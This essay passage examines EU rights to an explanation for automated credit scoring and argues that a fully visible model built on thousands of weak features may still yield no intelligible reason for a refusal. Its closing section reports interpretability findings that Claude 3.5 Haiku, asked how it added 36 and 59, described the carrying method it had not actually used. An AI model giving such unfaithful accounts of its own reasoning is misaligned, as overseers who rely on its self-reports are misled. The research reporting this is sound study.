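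The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

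Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether such automated decision-making exists and, "at least in those cases", obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company must also tell them the "envisaged consequences" for them.

### The SCHUFA ruling of 2023

Credit bureaus calculate scores but leave the lending to banks, so it wasn't clear whether the bureaus made decisions. In July 2018 a German man asked TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the credit bureau SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, calculated with a scorecard made for that bank's loans. TeamBank took this to mean a high risk and refused him, although SCHUFA had no record of him missing a payment. When he asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA listed the general types of data it used but kept its formula secret.

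If the bank alone had made a decision, it would have owed the applicant an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, closed this gap. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the ruling as holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

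Björkegren and Grissen suggested that a phone company could give lenders a single number and keep the features to itself. On this reasoning, the company would have to explain the number. A laboratory might also have to explain its polygenic score if a clinic followed it closely enough, though doctors usually consider many other things. But the SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much anyone had to explain.

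### A refusal over €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns an Austrian woman, called CK in the judgment. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated system to rate her as not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic to her. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her anything more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had made its prediction.

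CK had won, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. It had told her nothing new since the judgment. She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company still had to give her. The expert listed:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
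- the value it had assigned to her on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value.

He or she also wanted the company to list scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the accuracy of what she had been told.

Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed a score showing that CK had very good credit standing, yet the phone company had refused her for poor credit. This contradiction was a good reason to check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what counts as "meaningful information", and whether that information must allow the person to verify that the explanation is true.

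With everything on the expert's list, CK could have inspected the score almost as thoroughly as Dun & Bradstreet's own staff could. The expert was asking for a transparent model, and the CJEU had to decide whether EU law required one.

### What the Court required

The judges began with the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across the official versions. The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one relevant and the Spanish one significant, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The CJEU decided that these meanings complement each other, so an explanation must be relevant and useful as well as clear.

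The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach a particular result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it.

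The Court rejected two kinds of disclosure, "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company also cannot excuse itself by saying that its calculations are complicated.

The Court gave less guidance on what would count as an adequate explanation. The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. For a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result, if that differed from the favourable one it had disclosed.

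The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list or say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. It pointed out that she could check her personal data under a separate part of Article 15. But a short explanation is harder to check, even though it is easier to understand. If a company says that her address mattered most, she can confirm that the company has the right address, but she would need the weights to confirm that the address mattered most.

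Scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" occurs only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that sets out a law's purposes but is not binding on its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Court settled this dispute. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, still reports that scholars are divided between a limited right to be informed and a full right to an explanation. The Court did refer to "a genuine right to an explanation", so it now seems clear that the right exists, but its content is much less clear. A position paper in the German parliament's Lobbyregister notes that the judges did not specify which information a company must provide.

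### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because a country can't settle every conflict between secrecy and access in advance.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data, as the expert's list of other customers' scores might have done.

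Someone other than the company can therefore inspect the whole formula even if the borrower can't. This may be the best available check on whether a short explanation is honest. An official with the full table of weights for the 2,500-feature lending model could confirm the total, look for forbidden features, and test the score on many people for signs of discrimination, but would be no better placed than the borrower to say why the model had refused him.

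### What a lender with 2,500 weak features could say

Suppose the lender sends a refused borrower all 2,500 of his feature values, the weights and the cut-off. The disclosure would almost certainly fail, although the lender might argue that the ruling does not apply because the formula uses only multiplication and addition and so is not complex in the usual sense. The Court objected to formulas that are not concise and intelligible, and 2,500 lines of numbers are not concise.

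The lender could try one sentence instead: "We added up 2,500 facts from your phone and bank records, counted each equally, and refused you because the total was too low." This is true and easy to understand, but it is very close to what Dun & Bradstreet told CK about "equal weighting", which the Austrian court found inadequate.

Whether the CJEU would accept the sentence depends on which part of its judgment matters most. The Court asked for the procedure and principles, with enough detail for people to understand which data the company used. The sentence supplies the procedure, and a short list of data types might cover the rest. But the Court also said that people must understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it, and it called this the main purpose of the right. The stricter reading, under which the sentence fails, is therefore more convincing. The sentence gives the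 borrower nothing to contest except perhaps the use of such a score at all.

The Court suggested saying what change in the data would have changed the result, which works well on a scorecard. On Willis's card, an applicant with 225 points and no savings account would have scored 246 with one, above the 240 needed for outright approval. In the 2,500-feature model, even a very large change of three standard deviations in one feature adds only 3 points. About 3% of refused applicants are within 3 points of the cut-off. The lender would have to tell the other 97% that no ordinary change to any single fact would have made a difference.

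It could describe several changes together. The average defaulter is 50 points short of the cut-off, and he would reach it if his eighteen worst features all rose to the halfway point between repayers and defaulters. Eighteen items fit on one page, and this is the kind of statement the Court described. The borrower could also check those eighteen records for errors.

But these eighteen features explain his refusal no better than a notice with four reasons would, because an average repayer's eighteen worst features add up to within a point of the same total. The next eighteen features on the refused borrower's list would have gained him about 41 points, so they matter nearly as much as the first eighteen. Many other combinations would also have changed the result. Telling him about one is accurate, but may lead him to believe the lender refused him because of those particular facts.

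Reporting groups of features instead would make the list concise, but it would be intelligible only if he could tell what the groups stood for.

The suggestion works much better if steadiness of income affects all 2,500 features. An increase of one standard deviation in steadiness then raises every feature by 0.02 and the total by 50 points, so the lender could tell the average defaulter that he would probably have reached the cut-off if his income had been that much steadier. Strictly, steadiness is not among the personal data the lender used, and the lender would first have had to discover it. The judgment does not expressly require a company to do this research, but the company may have no other way to give a concise explanation.

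### What national courts have asked for since

The Wiesbaden court that had sent the SCHUFA case to the CJEU decided the case on 19 November 2025. PPC Land reports that the court required SCHUFA to rank the factors behind the man's score by influence and to explain how changes in his data would have altered the score. SCHUFA must also explain why the types of data it used predict creditworthiness, and why a score of 85.96% counted as a high risk. It may keep its formula and its comparison groups secret. The ruling allowed appeals, and it left Hesse's data protection authority to choose how to enforce these duties.

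This requirement goes further than the American duty to state principal reasons, under which a lender can cite a factor without explaining its connection to repayment. It comes close to what Noel Capon wanted in 1982, but it could be very hard to satisfy with alternative data. For example, a lender that marks people down for a regular texting rhythm may know only that, in its records, such people repaid less often.

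SCHUFA could rank its factors even if it had thousands, but if all of them were weak, the man would learn almost nothing from the ranking. The Wiesbaden judges seem to have assumed that a few factors matter much more than the rest.

In April 2025, a regional court in Bavaria ordered a credit agency to tell a woman which data had affected her score, how, and with what weight (LG Bayreuth, 2025). It held that general information about the method was not enough and that trade secrets did not prevent disclosure. For the 2,500-feature model, the answer about weight would be that each feature has the same weight as every other.

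A few weeks earlier, another Bavarian court had reached the opposite conclusion. LG München II (2025) held that a company need not explain its scoring logic unless there is an automated decision under Article 22, and accepted that the algorithm was a trade secret. The duty to explain can therefore depend heavily on whether a bank draws strongly on the score. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a court in Bamberg was willing to infer this from the score's commercial use and letters from banks, even if the score was not the only reason for refusing someone.

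In Austria, the privacy group noyb (2025) published a decision finding that a company had broken the GDPR by automatically calculating and passing on a customer's "RiskIndicator", and had failed to give him meaningful and understandable information about the logic. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* reports a less demanding ruling by the Amsterdam appeal court, which required companies to disclose only aggregate weights. These describe how a model works in general, not how it treated one person.

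A company can also respond by changing the score. Blasek (2025), in slides for a German legal conference, says SCHUFA used more than 250 criteria for its six industry scores, some of them hard to explain. In April 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score with twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points, so people can calculate their own scores by adding up the points. The Wiesbaden judges saw this as a reason to doubt that SCHUFA needed to keep the old explanations secret. SCHUFA says it began working on transparency in 2022, before either CJEU ruling.

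This solution requires twelve strong criteria, which the lender with 2,500 weak features does not have. If SCHUFA's short score predicts about as well as its old ones, most of the old criteria added little accuracy but kept borrowers from getting an explanation.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed substantial amendments to the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions. If adopted, they could affect who is entitled to an explanation.

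### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 2026, gives borrowers a separate right to request human intervention when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, divides this right into three safeguards: a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to express a view, and a review of the assessment and its outcome. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, according to the text on the legal site Lawplayer.

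The right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect. The processing need only be involved in the assessment, so a bank could not avoid the right by having an employee make the final decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the directive's wording is similar enough to the GDPR's to make the GDPR an important guide to what the explanation must contain. If so, explanations under the directive will also have to be concise, and lenders will face the same difficulty with thousands of weak features.

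The directive may help borrowers more by limiting what lenders can score. According to the European Parliament's summary, lenders must assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and may not use social networks as an outside source. Bank transactions probably qualify, but the timing of someone's text messages seems unlikely to. A score restricted to financial facts would probably have fewer features, with plainer names, though a lender could still extract thousands of weak features from a few years of bank statements.

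### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also contains a right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A refusal based on thousands of tiny effects may have no main elements, just as it may have no principal reasons.

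Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help, but unlike the GDPR right, it applies only if the score counts as AI. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, it is likely to remain secondary to the GDPR.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The postponed duties for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026). But the amending regulation postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. It did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

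Even so, a refused borrower may not be able to use it yet. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit score is legally high-risk until those rules apply. The borrower could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already includes credit scoring.

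The lender has a stronger argument in Article 111. As amended, the Act applies to most high-risk systems in use before the postponed date only if their designs change significantly after it. A bank that introduces a score before December 2027 and does not change it might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Banks often recalculate a score's weights as they get new repayment records, and the amendment does not specify whether new weights for the same 2,500 features would count as a significant design change.

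## Whether the sum of many small effects can itself be a reason

American law requires lenders to state principal reasons, and the EU's AI Act requires organisations to explain the main elements of a decision. Both laws take for granted that a few things lie behind each result. The 2,500-feature lending model shows that this can be false, and the argument from it has five steps:

1. The borrower can see every feature, every weight and the rule for adding them up.
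2. No single feature and no short list of features accounts for his refusal.
3. No concept that people have summarises the features.
4. To give him an intelligible reason, the lender would have to cite a feature, a short list of features, or a concept that summarises many of them.
5. So the lender can show him the whole model without giving him an intelligible reason.

Steps 1 to 3 are true of the lending model by construction. They are less true of real scores, since the heart score has one strong region, 9p21, and researchers have named parts of the diabetes score. One clear case is enough to refute the idea that seeing a whole model guarantees a reason, though the argument would have little practical interest if no real score resembled that case. Step 4 is the most open to doubt because it is a claim about what people can use as a reason, and nothing in the arithmetic supports it.

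### Whether a model this large is transparent

An obvious reply is that a model with 2,500 features isn't transparent if transparency means simulatability, Lipton's strictest level, because nobody could work through it by hand. The argument would then not apply to such a model.

Räz gives a more careful account of what it takes to understand a model. He asks only how people grasp the function that turns inputs into outputs, not whether the model is true to the world. Philosophers have proposed that people grasp something when they can change parts of it and say what would follow, or when they can predict roughly how it will behave without calculating. Räz adds that people also grasp a function through the form of its equation. The borrower can do all of this. He knows that an increase of one in any feature adds one point, whatever his other values are. The borrower could also see at once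 that doubling every weight and the cut-off would change nobody's result.

Räz finds that models get harder to understand as they gain inputs, terms, curved effects and interactions, and he doubts that anyone can combine these into a single scale. The lending model has a great many inputs and terms but no curves or interactions, so on his account it is neither clearly transparent nor clearly opaque. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli calls a model fathomable if a person can take in all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can at least inspect it piece by piece. He counts large linear models as intelligible but not fathomable, and says that only practical limits such as working memory keep people from fathoming them.

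Removing those limits would not help the borrower much. With a perfect memory, he could hold all 2,500 contributions in mind and simulate the model perfectly, but he could still say only that he was refused because the minuses outweighed the pluses. The MMPI's depression scale has only 60 items and anyone can score it by hand, yet it is still puzzling that denying that one teases animals adds a point. So the size of the model can't fully explain why the reason is missing.

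Räz treats this kind of understanding as necessary but not sufficient. People have to know what a model predicts before they can challenge it, but knowing this doesn't tell them why the model works. He also mentions the usual remedy for a model's size, which is to use a sparse model that depends on only a few variables. In the lending model, keeping 250 features instead of 2,500 would cut accuracy from 84% to 62%, and 250 is still too many to explain to anyone.

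### Galton's board and the total as a reason

Another reply is that the total is itself the reason. Scientists often explain things by the combined effect of many small influences without listing them. In *Statistical Autonomous Explanations and the Patterns of Nature*, Holmes and Ariew give the example of a machine that Francis Galton presented to the Royal Institution in London in 1877. Pellets of shot fall through rows of pins into a line of compartments. Each pellet takes an irregular path, but the heap at the bottom always has nearly the same bell-shaped outline. Galton attributed this shape to "a host of independent petty influences".

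Ariew, Rice and Rohwer (2015), in *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Natural Selection*, argue that some statistical explanations don't need to mention causes. Galton wanted to know why the proportions of tall and short people stay the same from one generation to the next, even though the descendants of exceptionally tall people tend to drift back towards the average. On their reading, he assumed that heights follow a bell curve, then deduced from the mathematics of the curve that heights in the next generation would follow the same one. Similarly, physicists explain the pressure of a gas without tracing its 6 × 10²³ molecules. Tracing them all would leave out the important fact that a vast number of other paths would have produced the same pressure.

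If these are good explanations, step 4 looks too strict, because they include neither a short list of influences nor a concept that sorts the influences.

But Galton was explaining the shape of the heap, not where any particular pellet landed. On a board with 100 rows of pins, about 96% of pellets land within ten places of the middle, and the mathematics explains why. If someone asks how a particular pellet landed exactly ten places to the right, the only answer is that it bounced right 60 times and left 40 times, which just restates where it landed. The borrower's question is like the one about the pellet. Ariew and colleagues would probably agree, since they want to explain a stable pattern in a large population and leave out individual life histories.

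It would be different if somebody had propped up the left side of the board, so that every pin sent pellets to the right 55% of the time. Most pellets would then land right of the middle, and the slope would help to explain why this one did. In the version of the lending model where steadiness of income affects every feature, steadiness helps to explain the score in the same way. Where the features are independent, all they have in common is that each weakly predicts whether the applicant will repay, so if the lender tells him that it refused him because he is the kind of person who defaults, it is only repeating its prediction.

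"High inherited risk" is a better reason because it has implications beyond the disease itself. If a patient's polygenic score is two standard deviations above the mean, and her parents chose each other without regard to the score, her brother's score will on average be one standard deviation above the mean. He has about one chance in eight of scoring as high as she does, compared with one in 44 for a stranger. Her children's scores will also average one standard deviation above the mean if their father's is at the mean. "High inherited risk" also implies that she has carried this part of her risk since birth and did not acquire it through her diet. The phrase can mislead her if the score does not track causes in her own body, as the education score shows. By contrast, "high credit risk" implies only that the borrower will probably default, which the lender has already told him.

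A total can also justify a decision without explaining the prediction behind it. In the lending model, where half of all applicants default, about 88% of people with the average defaulter's score default. That is a good reason for a lender to refuse a loan, and the borrower can understand it. Similarly, American employment law requires a hiring test to have a manifest relationship to job performance, and Selbst and Barocas note that a whole model can have this relationship even if none of its features does. In *Soroka*, by contrast, the appeal court wanted Target to connect particular questions to the job.

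Step 4 therefore needs to be narrower. The lender can give the total as its reason for refusing him, but not as a reason for expecting him to default. He needs that second kind of reason if he thinks the prediction is wrong.

### Records of how the lender built and tested the score

Perhaps the borrower doesn't need a reason for the prediction, as long as the lender can show that it built and tested the score with care. Selbst and Barocas argue for something close to this. They think intuition is a poor way to judge machine learning, which is most valuable when it finds true patterns that nobody would have guessed. People tend to reject a strange pattern or make up a story to explain it. When Selbst and Barocas were writing about a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, they could not agree from memory which animal had been in the snow, and either version would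 have made an equally convincing story.

Selbst and Barocas propose that developers keep records of what they were trying to achieve, what constraints they faced, which options they rejected, and how the organisation uses the output. In their main example, a lender scores applicants partly on social media data and turns down Black applicants more often than others. In court, the lead engineer can say only that social media data predict default, not why. Under the stricter rules that some other scholars favour, the lender would lose at that point. With good records, the engineer could show that her team had tried the score with and without the social media data, and that including them had narrowed the racial gap. Selbst and Barocas argue only that the court should consider this evidence, not that it should win the case. A lawsuit like this would be harder to bring today, because the CFPB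 has removed the effects test from Regulation B.

Records of this kind are well suited to a score made of weak features, where reading the weights reveals little. They could show why the lender collected phone records and who chose the cut-off. Some abuses have nothing to do with the weights and can be condemned without examining them. For example, Selbst and Barocas describe a predatory lender that uses an ordinary default score to find people in underserved communities who will accept inflated interest rates.

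*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) discusses Alex John London's argument that doctors already use drugs whose workings nobody understands if trials show a benefit, and that they should judge medical AI by the same standard. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma give a longer list of grounds for trusting a model, including validation, robustness tests, a record of past use and expert knowledge.

Grote thinks the comparison with drugs does not hold, because the results of a good drug trial often carry over to ordinary practice, while a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. One program for detecting eye disease did better than specialists during its development, but it could not grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was so poor. The phone-based credit score was much less accurate on later customers. Grote also worries that Durán and Jongsma's standard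 is vague. They define a reliable model as one more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a bad model might qualify.

He also objects that a model's overall accuracy does not show whether it is right about a particular patient, and that a doctor who can only defer to it has little to discuss with the patient. The first objection also applies to lending. The 2,500-feature model refuses about 16% of the people who would have repaid, and the lender's records of the model's tests are the same for them as for the defaulters.

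Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, also favours testing and record-keeping. In his view, a company that says nobody can understand its system chose to build it that way. But many lenders that use alternative data would struggle to meet his standards. He would reject a credit model that relied on how well applicants dress, even if clothing did predict repayment, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and a model needs to withstand manipulation. Alternative data such as the rhythm of someone's text messages is not obviously a better basis for a loan.

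Good records and honest tests can show that a lender was entitled to use its score, which may be most of what matters to a regulator. But a lender that relies on this defence justifies its refusal without telling the borrower why it expects him to default, and so concedes that a fully visible model can still fail to give reasons.

### Experts who cannot explain themselves

Human experts are not transparent either. An experienced doctor or loan officer may combine dozens of faint impressions and be unable to list them. Zerilli puts humans in the same class as the most complex neural networks, borrowing a description from the psychologist David Marr, who wrote of processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Zerilli classifies a large linear model as easier to understand than the loan officer it replaces, although Marr's phrase could almost describe the 2,500-feature model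 too. Earlier, in 2019, Zerilli and several co-authors warned against a double standard that demands more transparency from machines than from people.

According to Grote, Günther and Kasirzadeh answered that faults in machines come from human design choices, and that people must be able to examine the technical details to correct those faults. This may be a good objection for neural networks, but it is weak against an additive score, because anyone with access can examine every detail.

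A better answer comes from Zerilli's own account, in which people explain each other by citing beliefs and desires. For example, a judge gives a lenient sentence because she believes the offender is remorseful and wants to rehabilitate him. Zerilli follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in extending this to machines, since it is far easier to predict a chess computer by supposing it wants to win than by studying its circuits. He argues that such an explanation is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, as long as the explanation also matches what the system does.

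One could explain the lending model's decision by saying that the system wants loans to be repaid and believes this man won't repay. This fits the model's behaviour very well, but it includes nothing like the remorse in the judge's explanation, which the prosecutor can dispute by showing that the offender boasted about the crime. A chess computer's move may likewise depend on a threat to its queen, which an onlooker can see on the board. The lending model has no such intermediate consideration between the 2,500 facts and the prediction of default.

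Experts may invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, and some are bad, like the old credit clerks' verdict that an applicant looked shifty. Even so, a loan officer who says that a man's income looks irregular is making a claim that his payslips could disprove. Regulation B also requires lenders to give reasons whether they rely on judgement or scores, so holding both to the same standard would still mean giving reasons for a score.

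### What the borrower needs reasons for

How much a missing reason matters depends on what the person would have done with it. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, roughly the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to plan around the rules. This ability matters most in hierarchical institutions that people have not chosen to join. Vredenburgh argues that people are owed explanations of what leads to decisions under the rules and of what justifies the rules, and that the burden of providing them is tolerable.

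The lending model does little to help a borrower plan or dispute its prediction. He would have to know what to change in order to plan. The average defaulter would reach the cut-off if each of the 2,500 facts about him improved by a fiftieth of a standard deviation, but nobody could follow that advice. A borrower would also need a specific claim to deny in order to dispute the prediction. Seeing the whole model still helps him correct a wrong record, object to the use of phone data, or argue that the cut-off is too strict.

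How much accuracy we lose by giving him a fuller explanation depends on the data. Out of every 500 applicants who would repay, the full model refuses about 80, while a ten-feature version, short enough to explain, would refuse about 237. The additional 157 people might reasonably prefer a loan to an explanation. With real data, the loss can be much smaller. Burisch found that personality scales built from items with an evident meaning predicted about as well as scales built without regard to meaning.

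Several writers doubt that there is a general right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Kroll objects that an individual right does not address effects on whole groups, such as discrimination. A lender could give every refused applicant an accurate list of reasons while its score treated one group unfairly, and no applicant could detect the unfairness from his own list.

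Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, make a narrower criticism, aimed at software that explains a black-box model's predictions after it has made them. They say these explanations often fail to guide people's actions or reveal the real reasons for a decision, and so give no proper basis for blame. Where an explanation is necessary, they prefer models that are simple from the start, usually additive ones, and accept that this will sometimes reduce accuracy.

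The 2,500-feature model is additive, so the list of its contributions shows exactly what moved the score. The model is therefore sincere by Babic and Cohen's standards, but the list still gives the borrower no guidance on what to do. A lender that follows their advice needs an additive model with few features, or one whose features can be grouped under a few names.

The critics are right that people can sometimes do without a reason. A patient whose doctor offers her a statin because of her high score loses little by not knowing which variants raised it, as long as the drug helps people with high scores and she can turn it down. The borrower has no choice about being refused, so he needs a reason more than she does, but the lender is no better able than her doctor to give one.

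### Alien concepts and the summary-variable test

Step 3 would be true if the 2,500 features shared no concept at all. It would also be true if they shared a concept too strange for people to grasp now, though people might eventually learn it. People who worry about incomprehensible machines often imagine this second case.

One way to tell the difference is to check whether a few summary variables can replace the thousands of weights without loss of accuracy. The summary variables must do more than add up the same weighted features, because otherwise the total score would pass the test by itself, as would 25 subtotals of a hundred features each, however arbitrary the groups. A useful summary might be something the lender can measure separately, such as steadiness of income, which it could take from payslips. Or it might let the lender predict features that it did not use to construct the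 summary.

The lender can look for such a summary in its own records, using a method that psychologists have long applied to questionnaires. It splits the 2,500 features at random into two halves and adds up each half for every past borrower. Then it checks whether people with a low total on one half also tend to have a low total on the other. The expected correlations for the two versions of the lending model are:

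| Version of the model | All past borrowers | Defaulters only |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.33 | 0 |
| Features that share steadiness of income | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The figures for all borrowers could easily mislead the lender. Repayers tend to do slightly better than defaulters on both halves of the score, so the halves would be correlated even if the features were otherwise independent. Among defaulters alone, that difference plays no part, and any remaining correlation must come from something else the features share. A few hundred defaulters would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.33 from zero.

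If the halves agree, the lender can try to identify the shared factor, measure it directly, and see whether it predicts as well as the weights did. Steadiness of income easily passes this test, since measuring it directly predicts better than adding up the features. A shared factor may also be of no use to the borrower, such as the week in which he signed up for his phone contract. If a shared factor predicts well but people have no word for it, the lender has found an alien concept. If the halves don't agree, no single factor influences all the features in the same direction, though smaller factors could still link groups of a few dozen.

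Genetic scores need a different check, because two halves of a score can be unrelated even if all the variants act on the same organ. The diabetes score passes a loose version of the test. Some of its named groups help predict complications among patients with the same total score, and leaving out the vague residual group would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. But each group is still a long sum. Whether the heart score would pass is much less clear, since most of its well-established variants have no known link to a risk factor such as cholesterol or blood pressure.

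The argument therefore does not depend on alien concepts. The lending model with independent features contains none, and its owner still cannot say why it predicts that a particular man will default. Showing that a real score cannot be explained is much harder, because researchers who fail to find a summary may have tried the wrong ones.

### What opening a neural network might yield

Work on how language models do arithmetic suggests that researchers who hope to find concepts inside neural networks may find something more like a long sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of several language models that produce the answers to simple problems. They found many individual neurons acting as rules of thumb, rather than a general procedure like the one children learn at school or a memorised table of answers. A neuron might, for example,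 respond when one of the numbers fell within a certain range, and make the answers that fitted this pattern more likely. The combined effect of many such rules produced the correct answer.

This resembles an additive score over weak features, except that people can describe many of the rules in words. Someone who asked why such a model answered 95 to 36 + 59 would get a list of rules that each made 95 slightly more likely.

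Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, then found a more compact description than the long list of rules. They found that three mid-sized models each represented numbers as points on a kind of spiral. A number's place on the spiral reflects its overall size and its position in several repeating cycles, including the cycle of last digits. They proposed that the models add two numbers by combining their positions, much as people add hours on a clock face. This is a mild example of an alien concept, since hardly anyone thinks of addition as movement along a spiral, but a person can learn it in a few minutes.

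Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the answer while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation is clear and familiar, but it does not describe what the model did. Babic and Cohen make the same complaint about explanations produced after the fact.

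A lender that opened up a neural network for credit scoring might find a few summary variables it could describe to the borrower, or thousands of small rules from which he would learn no more than from the 2,500 weights. A loan refusal is also harder to check than arithmetic. Anyone can check that 36 + 59 is 95 without knowing how the model got there, but if a lender refuses a man a loan because it predicts he will default, nobody finds out whether he would have repaid it.
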